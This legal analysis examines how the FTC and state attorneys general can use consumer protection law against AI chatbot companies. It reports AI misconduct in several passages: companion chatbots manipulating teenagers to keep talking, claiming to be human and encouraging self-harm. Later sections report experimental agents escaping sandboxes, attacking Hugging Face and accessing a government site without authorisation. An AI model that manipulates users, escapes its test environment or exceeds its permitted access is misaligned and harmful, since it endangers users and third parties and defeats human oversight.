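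OpenAI's statements about whether chatbot output is factual also appear to conflict. In *Walters*, OpenAI told the court that AI-generated content is "probabilistic and not always factual", while in Florida it defends ChatGPT's answers as factual information. Both statements can be true, since an unreliable source is sometimes right. Federal procedure also lets a defendant plead inconsistent defences, and courts usually hold a company to its earlier position only if it won by taking it. OpenAI did win *Walters*, so plaintiffs have a reason to cite that brief against it.

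## What can the Federal Trade Commission do about chatbots under Section 5?

The FTC can act against a chatbot company without waiting for an injured user to sue. Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers almost any consumer product. So far the agency has mainly used it against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. It has demanded information from the makers of companion chatbots, but it doesn't appear to have sued any of them over how a chatbot interacts with users. Winning such a case might achieve less than most people expect, because for a first violation the FTC can usually get an order about future conduct but no penalty.

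### Deception

Courts have largely adopted the test for deception in the FTC's 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means that it affects consumers' choices or conduct, as the agency's consumer protection director explained in a speech (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*).

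The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. If the company aims its product at a particular group, such as 13-year-olds, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so an untested claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true.

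Suppose an app store listing describes a companion app as suitable from age 12, but the company's own tests show that its characters regularly send sexual messages to accounts with a stated age of 12. The rating is a representation, a reasonable parent would believe it, and it directly affects whether the parent allows the app. The FTC would need the test results, which it has the power to demand, but not an expert on adolescent psychology.

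A character's own claim to be human is a harder case, though the FTC has dealt with something similar. In 2016 the agency settled with the operators of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, after alleging that fake profiles of women lured men into paying for memberships. By the same logic, a company is responsible when its software poses as a person, even if no employee typed the words. The case settled, so it left no ruling for the FTC to cite.

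Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* reports that some critics call chatbots "emotionally deceptive" by design, because companies build them to seem empathetic and create the illusion of a relationship. This theory is hard to apply because the law requires that a reasonable person be misled. "I missed you" is false when a program writes it, but a teenager who knows she is talking to software may enjoy the line without believing it. The FTC would have to show that reasonable teenagers do believe it, despite any notice at the top of the screen.

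### Unfairness

The FTC can bring an unfairness case without a false statement, so unfairness is the natural basis for challenging a product's design. Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The practice must cause or be likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury themselves, and the injury must not be outweighed by "countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". The FTC may treat established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

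The FTC has applied its unfairness authority to a dangerous product before. International Harvester made gasoline tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the fuel cap, burning several people, at least one fatally. In 1984 the Commission held that the company's failure to warn farmers was unfair but not deceptive. It was not deceptive because accidents were rare relative to the number of tractors sold, so a farmer who assumed that his tractor was reasonably safe had not been badly misled. It was unfair because the burns were severe, farmers could not guard against a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little.

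The agency also limited what counts as injury in a 1980 policy statement, on which Congress based the 1994 wording. Under that statement, injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety. Speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not either, which makes a case about loneliness difficult.

### A companion that keeps a teenager talking

Suppose a 15-year-old with few friends talks to a companion character for three hours most evenings. When she types that she is going to bed, the character replies that it will be lonely without her and asks another question, and she stays for another 20 minutes. The company has tuned the character to lengthen conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of goodbyes with tactics like these. In their experiments,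 adults stayed longer mostly out of curiosity or irritation rather than enjoyment.

The FTC would first have to identify the unfair practice. It could object to offering companion chatbots to minors at all, or only to replies that discourage a minor from leaving. Its choice affects every element of the unfairness test.

**Substantial injury.** Lost sleep is a health matter, so it can count, and the FTC can add up small injuries to many people. If 500,000 minors each lose 20 minutes on three nights a week, together they lose 500,000 hours of sleep every week. But teenagers also lose sleep to novels and video games, and the agency would need evidence that the sleep lost to chatbots damages health. It could instead rely on a small risk of suicide, as it relied on a small risk of burns in the tractor case. It would then have to show that the practice is likely to injure users as a group, so one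 teenager's psychiatric history would matter less than in the families' lawsuits against OpenAI. However, studies that could show this for minors are scarce, and the companies hold the best data.

**Not reasonably avoidable.** The company would say that she can close the app. That is a decent argument for an adult, but she is 15, and the tactic works at the moment she is trying to leave. The company would then say that her parents could have prevented the harm. Amazon made a similar argument when the FTC sued over children's in-app purchases, and a federal judge in Seattle rejected it in 2016. Parents can't prevent a harm they don't know about. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), published by a technology policy think tank, recommends parental controls over blanket bans. Controls that parents know about and can use would weaken the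 FTC's case on this element, which gives companies a reason to build them.

**Benefits.** Companion chatbots may comfort isolated teenagers. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit agency. That figure shows demand, but not whether the advice helped. If the FTC challenges companions for minors as a whole, it must weigh all the comfort and companionship they provide against the injuries, and it could easily lose. Challenging only the replies that discourage users from leaving would put few benefits at stake, because the company could remove those replies and keep the character.

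Injury is the weakest element, and narrowing the practice the FTC challenges makes it weaker. The agency would then have to show that the replies at bedtime, and not the girl's whole attachment to the character, caused a substantial injury. The most useful evidence would be a company's own experiment comparing what happened to minors who received such replies with what happened to those who did not.

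### DoNotPay and the other cases about AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned familiar business opportunity schemes, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. One of these, FBA Machine, promised customers a substantial income from online shops run with AI software, and allegedly took more than $15 million from them. The proposed settlement bans the company and its owner from selling business opportunities and imposes a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because they could not pay. The owner of another, Ecommerce Empire Builders, accepted a similar ban in May 2025 and agreed to hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC's list of AI cases.

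DoNotPay is the closest of the five to an ordinary chatbot case. The company advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could replace human lawyers and produce valid legal documents. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn customers about the service's limits and stop making such claims without evidence, according to BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. The FTC made the order final in January 2025. DoNotPay could keep selling the chatbot because the complaint was about its advertising.

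The same rule would apply to a company that advertises its companion chatbot as a remedy for loneliness or anxiety. The company would need good evidence before making that claim, and the FTC could bring the case without proving that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

The agency has continued to bring cases of this kind under President Trump. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several. Workado had to stop overstating the accuracy of a tool it marketed as detecting AI-written text. A large media company agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms $25,000 each, over an "Active Listening" service that supposedly targeted ads by listening to people's conversations. According to the FTC, the service never listened to anyone and consisted of resold email lists. Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, accepted an $18 million judgment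 in March 2026 over its claims about earnings and refunds. The company and its owners could not pay the full amount, so they will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reports. In each case the FTC objected to what the seller told customers about the product, not to anything a chatbot said to a user.

### Why the FTC set aside its order against Rytr

Rytr, the fifth company in the sweep, sold a writing assistant with 43 templates, one of which drafted customer reviews. A user entered a few words and received a detailed review, often with specifics the user had not supplied. The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. Its complaint, summarised in the Federal Register, alleged both that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that it had acted unfairly by offering a service with almost no legitimate use. Rytr agreed not to offer any review-writing service,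 under an order that would normally have lasted 20 years. The Commission made the order final on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of its two Republican members, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

Holyoak's main objection was that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a draft. She also argued that commissioners should not make law through settlements based on theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change their behaviour.

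A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the Commission voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the complaint had never described a violation, because Rytr had not written deceptive material itself, its product had honest uses, and nobody had alleged that it knew of customers breaking the law. The commissioners rejected the unfairness theory because the complaint contained too little about injury and no evidence about how the benefits compared with the harm. Quoting Ferguson's dissent, they added that the original theory would equally condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and any other tool that someone might use to make a false advertisement.

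On the evidence in the complaint, the dissenters had the better argument. But the reasoning gives little help to a company that makes companion chatbots, because Rytr's customers would have had to do something dishonest before anyone was hurt, whereas a companion chatbot deals directly with the person it may injure. The passage on unfairness is more useful to such a company, which could quote it in its defence to show that the Commission expects facts about injury and benefits.

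### Snap's My AI and the 2025 study

The FTC came closest to suing over a companion chatbot on January 16, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it announced that it had sent the Justice Department a complaint against Snap. The complaint concerned "risks and harms" to young users from My AI, a chatbot Snap had added to its messaging app Snapchat. The inquiry grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). The agency doesn't usually publicise such referrals, and it did not release the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) described the case as a potential child privacy suit, while EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) emphasised the risk of harm to children.

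Three Democrats voted for the announcement, and the FTC recorded Ferguson and Holyoak as absent. Ferguson called the meeting "farcical". In his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), he wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment, and he promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed it. He became chairman four days later. The department does not appear to have filed anything, so neither the theory nor his objections have become public in full.

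Eight months later, on September 11, 2025, the FTC under Ferguson voted 3-0 to order seven companies to report on their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply.

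The questions are central to an unfairness case. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, listed further topics, including how much time each age group spends with companions, how often minors have sexual conversations with them, and whether parents have any controls. Truthful answers would give the FTC much of the evidence of injury that outsiders lack.

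The FTC does not appear to have published any results from its companion chatbot study by early December 2026. Its similar study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. On the same timetable, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

The FTC is also conducting a separate, faster-moving investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, which it confirmed on September 30, 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency opened the investigation that summer and reportedly sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither CBS nor ABC identified the conduct under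 examination. CBS linked the timing to incidents in which the companies' AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so the investigation may have little to do with companion chatbots. The FTC also demanded documents from OpenAI in 2023, reportedly about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, but no public case followed.

DiResta wrote in August 2026 that the agency had cut back on enforcement over what AI products do and was concentrating on what companies say about them. If the new investigation leads to a case about safety, that description will be out of date.

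### Penalties and refunds

FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as ABC's report noted, but the FTC normally can't get one for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek a penalty from a company that breaks an earlier order, knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or knew the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else. No such case about chatbots exists. Children's privacy is an exception, because a first violation of the FTC's children's privacy rule can bring a penalty.

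As of 2025, the maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC order was $53,088 per violation. Suppose a company's chatbot tells 10,000 teenagers that it is a licensed therapist. If the company has no earlier order, the penalty is zero. If an order already forbids the claim and a judge counts each conversation as a violation, the maximum is about $531 million, though judges usually award far less. Snap, Meta and Google already operate under FTC orders, mostly about privacy, but OpenAI and Character Technologies do not appear to.

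The FTC also generally needs the Justice Department to bring a penalty case, Bloomberg Law explains. If the department does not act within 45 days, the FTC can file the case itself. In the Snap matter, the decision would then have gone back to a Commission whose chairman opposed the complaint.

Refunds became harder to get in 2021, when the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the Act authorises injunctions but not repayment. For decades the FTC had gone straight to federal court under that section, and judges had ordered defendants to repay customers. Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans online, challenged this practice after a court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion over loan documents that could mislead borrowers about the cost.

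The FTC can still recover money under Section 19 of the Act, but more slowly. Unless the company has broken a rule, the agency must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A false claim that a chatbot has passed safety tests might meet that standard. A design that made teenagers too attached to a chatbot probably would not, because an engineer could honestly believe that making the character friendlier improved it.

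This is why many of the FTC's large recoveries come from cases under narrower laws. Air AI faced a judgment partly because the FTC accused it of breaking rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. Mufarrige credits the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which governs online subscriptions, with $2.5 billion from Amazon, including more than $1.5 billion for consumers. The act requires sellers to disclose all material terms before charging, and in a 2021 settlement the FTC applied it to MoviePass, a cinema subscription whose operators had allegedly hidden limits on the service. Companion apps also sell subscriptions, so a company that hid from paying users how its app worked might face a similar claim. But the FTC would have to persuade a judge that a danger to the user is a "term" of the subscription.

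### Rules and the reach of the agency

If the FTC had a rule about companion chatbots, it could seek penalties and refunds for the first violation. Making one is slow and can fail. Under a 1975 law, the agency must generally announce that it is considering a rule, publish a proposal, show that the practice is widespread, analyse the costs, and hold hearings if people ask for them. In 2019 the FTC started work on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, which it adopted in October 2024. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required cost analysis. In March 2026 the FTC began again by asking the public for comments.

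Mufarrige says he supports narrow rules that rest on strong empirical evidence and address a defined market failure. A rule against replies that discourage minors from logging off might be narrow enough, and the Section 6(b) study is the obvious source for the evidence it would need.

The FTC Act also excludes some organisations, including common carriers acting as such, and covers corporations only if they operate for their own profit or that of their members. These limits rarely matter for the large chatbots. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, but a for-profit company sells ChatGPT. The limits matter more for charities. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot, Tessa, after it gave weight-loss advice to people who had come for help with eating disorders. The FTC would have had difficulty bringing a Section 5 case against the association, even though the advice was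 dangerous.

The limit on the FTC's power over nonprofits isn't absolute. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the FTC could reach a nonprofit dental association because the association brought its members substantial economic benefits. In June 2026 the agency sued a nonprofit that works on transgender health, a case that Techdirt called clearly outside the agency's authority. The FTC can also demand documents from a nonprofit it has no power to sue. CBS reported that the agency planned to ask for information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

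### The president's control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress designed the FTC to be independent. It has up to five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on removal in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds.

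Slaughter sued, and a trial judge ordered the government to reinstate her. An appeals court left that order in force, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*). On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her six to three, holding that the limits on removal violate the Constitution and overruling *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

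The ruling leaves the tests for deception and unfairness as they were. It changes who decides when to use them, because the president can now fire commissioners who vote against his wishes. Much of this shift had already happened in practice. The Commission that set aside the Rytr order had two members, both Republicans, and cited a presidential order as a reason for acting.

A president who favours the chatbot industry can now have FTC investigations dropped and old orders reopened, while one alarmed by teenage suicides can push the agency to sue. An FTC settlement is therefore a less reliable guide to the next administration's policy than it used to be, and a company that redesigns a product to satisfy one set of commissioners may find that the next set wants something else.

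### Whether Section 5 covers product design

Supporters of a broad reading can point to the FTC Act's history. The members of Congress who settled its final wording in 1914 declined to list specific unfair practices because, their report explained, "[t]here is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." The Commission applied the statute to physical dangers in the tractor case, and the 1994 definition makes no exception for software. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) wrote that chatbots, despite their ability to imitate human thought, are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer protection law. He cited Adam Raine's death and reports of sexual role-play with minors, and urged the FTC to act if the facts showed a violation. Meador is a Republican, so the broad view isn't confined to one party.

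Opponents worry that "unfair" will come to mean whatever commissioners dislike. The agency faced similar criticism when it proposed in 1978 to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), which criticises the agency's newer proposal on the accuracy of AI, recalls that a *Washington Post* editorial said the 1978 plan would make the FTC a "great national nanny", and that Congress curbed its powers. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for that rule or any similar rule on advertising to children. The prohibition, which is still law, covers advertising and not chatbots, but it shows how Congress reacted when the agency tried to use unfairness to protect children from persuasion.

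The case against NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, suggests where the two sides can agree. The FTC alleged in July 2024 that the company had sent teenagers fake messages that seemed to come from real people, and had sold subscriptions by promising to reveal the senders. All five commissioners voted for the case, and NGL agreed to pay $5 million and bar users under 18. The two Republicans added that Section 5 could not necessarily be used against every anonymous messaging app marketed to children, according to a Verge article republished by The Verge Today. On that approach, selling teenagers a risky product may not break the law unless the company also deceives them.

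The opponents are right about broad claims against chatbots. The FTC could not easily prove that companion chatbots for teenagers do more harm than good overall, and a court would no longer defer to its reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Their argument is weaker against a claim about a single feature that the company could drop without losing much. The tractor case, for example, was about a missing warning, and nobody thought it threatened tractor sales.

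Companies would still need to know in advance which features are at risk. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, asked the FTC for better guidance on what makes an AI practice unfair or deceptive. The agency also has a practical reason to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not forbid any particular act. An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe for lonely teenagers" would probably fail for the same reason. An order forbidding the chatbot to urge minors to stay after they say goodbye would be specific enough, but the company could object that the order controls what its chatbot says. A court would then have to face the First Amendment question that Judge Conway left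 open in *Garcia*.

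## What have state attorneys general done with consumer protection law?

State attorneys general can usually collect a civil penalty for a company's first violation, which the FTC can't do under Section 5. In 2026 they sued Character.AI and then OpenAI, objecting to a wider range of conduct with each major suit. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, mainly over its public statements about children's safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the design of ChatGPT, and California sued it in November over experiments on unreleased models. California's statute is probably broad enough for a case about unreleased models, but Florida's probably isn't. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on the merits of either suit against OpenAI.

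### How state acts differ from Section 5

Most state acts borrow the wording of Section 5, and Florida's requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret it. The test for deception is therefore much the same, but the penalties differ. In the earlier example of a chatbot that told 10,000 teenagers it was a licensed therapist, the FTC could collect nothing. If each conversation counts as a violation, Kentucky could ask for up to $20 million, California for up to $25 million from each defendant, and Florida for up to $100 million. Kentucky and Florida would have to prove that the company acted willfully, which in Florida means only that it knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

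Unfairness can also be easier to prove under state law. Florida courts have long used the test that the FTC adopted in the 1960s, before narrowing it in 1980. Under the older test, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is immoral, oppressive, "unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Because of the word "or", a practice might qualify without a measurable injury, which was the hardest thing to prove in the FTC's hypothetical case about a teenager kept up at night. Some Florida rulings use the newer federal test, so the state's lawyers plead both. Kentucky's legislature set a stricter standard by defining "unfair" as unconscionable.

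California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice. A practice that breaches another law counts as "unlawful". For example, California forbids people without a licence to present themselves as psychologists. If a court held a company responsible for a chatbot that did so, the attorney general could treat the breach as unfair competition and seek $2,500 for each violation, regardless of the penalty under the licensing law.

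Consumers can sue under many of these acts too. In California, private plaintiffs can recover what they paid but not damages or penalties. Since 2004 they have also had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general.

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and the president, who can now steer the FTC, cannot fire these state officials. Attorneys general have also acted across party lines. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, urging them to guard against delusional outputs and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). They also asked the companies to let outside auditors test systems before release and publish their findings. The letter is not legally binding, but it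 may still matter in court because a company that received it will struggle to claim that it didn't know about the danger.

### Public nuisance

Attorneys general increasingly add a claim of public nuisance to their consumer protection suits. This centuries-old English doctrine covers unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a highway or river. A state can sue without showing that any particular person was hurt. The main remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the hazard or pay for its removal.

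Governments have had mixed results using nuisance law against makers of lawful products. Several California counties and cities won a case against three companies over lead paint, which the companies or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes while knowing it endangered children. An appeals court upheld most of the liability in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. It held that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product, partly because a manufacturer no longer controls a product once it has sold it.

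A chatbot company keeps control of its product after release, whereas a drug maker can't change pills it has already sold. But chatbot harms usually occur in separate private conversations, and the Oklahoma judges distinguished injuries to individual users of a product from the loss of something people share, such as clean water or an open road.

### Kentucky's suit over Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Law called it the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm. Texas had used its consumer protection act against an AI company earlier, but over advertising. In 2024 it settled with Pieces Technologies, which claimed that the software it sold hospitals to summarise patients' records had an extremely low rate of serious errors.

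Coleman's central theory is also deception. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the company's public statements with its characters' alleged behavior. In January 2023 Shazeer said the app would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". By early 2024 the company promised on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Coleman alleges that the characters encouraged suicide and eating disorders, had sexual conversations with minors, and assured children that they were real. Some used the names of characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

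Some of these statements would be weak evidence on their own, because "should never" can express an aim and courts usually do not treat a company's vague praise of its own product as deceptive. The alleged omissions, such as not telling parents that the company's characters might claim to be human, look stronger because a reasonable parent would want to know that.

Character Technologies could argue that it had warned users and kept improving the app. It displayed a notice in every chat that the characters were not real people, added a tool for parents in March 2025, and announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. Coleman anticipates these defenses. He alleges that the parents' tool reported how long a child spent with each character but not what they talked about, and that a child could get around it by changing the email address on the account. He also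 alleges that children could still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate.

Unlike the bereaved parents, his office had obtained internal documents from the company before it sued. It got them under a confidentiality agreement and blacked out parts of the public complaint to honour that agreement. An attorney general can gather evidence before a motion to dismiss, while a private plaintiff normally has to survive one first.

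Coleman brought five counts, for unfair and deceptive practices, unfair collection of children's data, breaches of two sets of privacy protections, and unjust enrichment. He calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous", but he did not bring a product liability or public nuisance claim. He is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation and the defendants' profits from the conduct. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that he also wants an order barring the company from deception and unfairness in designing and promoting the app.

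The company's bankruptcy in October makes it harder for Kentucky to collect money. The automatic stay normally exempts a state's suit to enforce its consumer protection law, so the case can continue, but Kentucky could not collect a judgment from the company outside the bankruptcy. Shazeer and De Freitas are not bankrupt, so the claims against them matter more than they did in January.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

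On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County. He said at a news conference that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one that treats alleged breaches of the federal children's privacy law as unfair practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

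Part of the suit resembles Kentucky's. Uthmeier cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and advertisements that show it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or a family tamale business. He contrasts these with research that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, and objects that the advertisements did not warn that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. Whether that notice is enough depends on what a customer understood from the advertisement before opening the app.

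Most of the suit concerns design. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT feigns human emotion to win users' trust, encourages compulsive use, lacks adequate age checks and makes tips on self-harm and mass murder readily available, even to young children. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also highlights the allegation that users have lost critical thinking skills. Under this design theory, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it had said nothing about safety. Uthmeier wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent court orders on warnings and on data about children under 13.

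The design claims have several weak points. Florida's trade practices act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. That may be why Uthmeier added negligence and product liability counts, but it is unclear whose injuries Florida is suing for under those counts. In 2001 a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit to recover its gun violence costs from gun makers. The judges saw the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts, and OpenAI can argue that Florida is trying to regulate chatbots the same way.

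Uthmeier also argues that ChatGPT's risks outweigh its benefits partly because OpenAI's leaders have said that AI could cause human extinction. This argument fits design defect law poorly, because the law compares a product with a safer version of the same product, and Altman's warnings were about far more powerful future systems. The narrower allegations, about age checks and conversations on self-harm, fit the legal test better.

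Altman is a defendant because Uthmeier alleges that Altman personally approved ChatGPT's features and pushed out the GPT-4o model without sufficient safety review. To hold him liable, Florida has to show that he took part in the conduct, or that he had authority over it and knew about it. Running a company that breaks the law is not enough. If Florida succeeds, Altman himself, and not only OpenAI, would owe any award against him.

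### State or federal court

OpenAI moved the Florida case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, and Florida asked for it to be sent back to state court, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026). Uthmeier had tried to keep the case in state court by writing in the complaint that he was bringing no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to illustrate public policy. Because a state isn't a "citizen" of any state, OpenAI could not rely on the usual rule for disputes between people from different states and needed a federal question instead.

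The federal court returned the case to Florida's courts, even though deciding the children's privacy count requires interpreting the federal law that OpenAI allegedly broke. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge held that state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law did not give the court jurisdiction. The judge also held that complete preemption did not apply. That rule turns a state claim into a federal one if Congress has taken over the whole field, and the Supreme Court has applied it to only a few statutes.

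The claims against Altman also went back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether OpenAI did anything wrong. It is a useful but non-binding precedent for other states because it suggests that they can borrow a federal standard and stay in their own courts. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October all filed in state court.

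On September 28, Uthmeier went much further than his complaint. He asked for a temporary injunction to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion relies on events that happened after he sued (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An OpenAI agent also gained unauthorised access to an Australian health department site.

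OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that people want to know that AI companies develop the technology safely, and that this starts with the companies themselves. He said OpenAI would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI had recently paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause weakens the case for an emergency order but supports Uthmeier's claim that the danger is real. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation, and no ruling appears to have been published by early December.

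### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took longer to act against OpenAI. In January 2025 he warned businesses that California was not the "wild west" of AI and that existing law already applied (Clough, *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'*, 2025). That September, after talking with Altman about children's safety, he said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). He announced an investigation a year later and sued on November 16, 2026.

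California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Agents are software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Bonta says that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while it experiments on them, tested these models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

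Bonta adds a more familiar accusation, that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but publicly disclosed 27.

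The suit names the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, its main for-profit company. Bonta wants the court to order an end to the practices and the abatement of a public nuisance. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, refunds, and any profits from the violations.

In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri responded that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. As in September, he was arguing for rules that cover the whole industry. That is a reasonable request to a legislature, but a defendant can't normally escape liability because its competitors may have done the same thing. OpenAI's better legal argument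 is that it has already fixed the problem. It says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and a judge may see less need for an order against conduct that has stopped. In response, Bonta points to the number of incidents and OpenAI's alleged refusal to give him details of all of them.

### What the penalties could come to

The California statute sets a penalty per violation but does not define a violation. Courts decide what to count, and their choice can change the maximum total penalty by a factor of hundreds.

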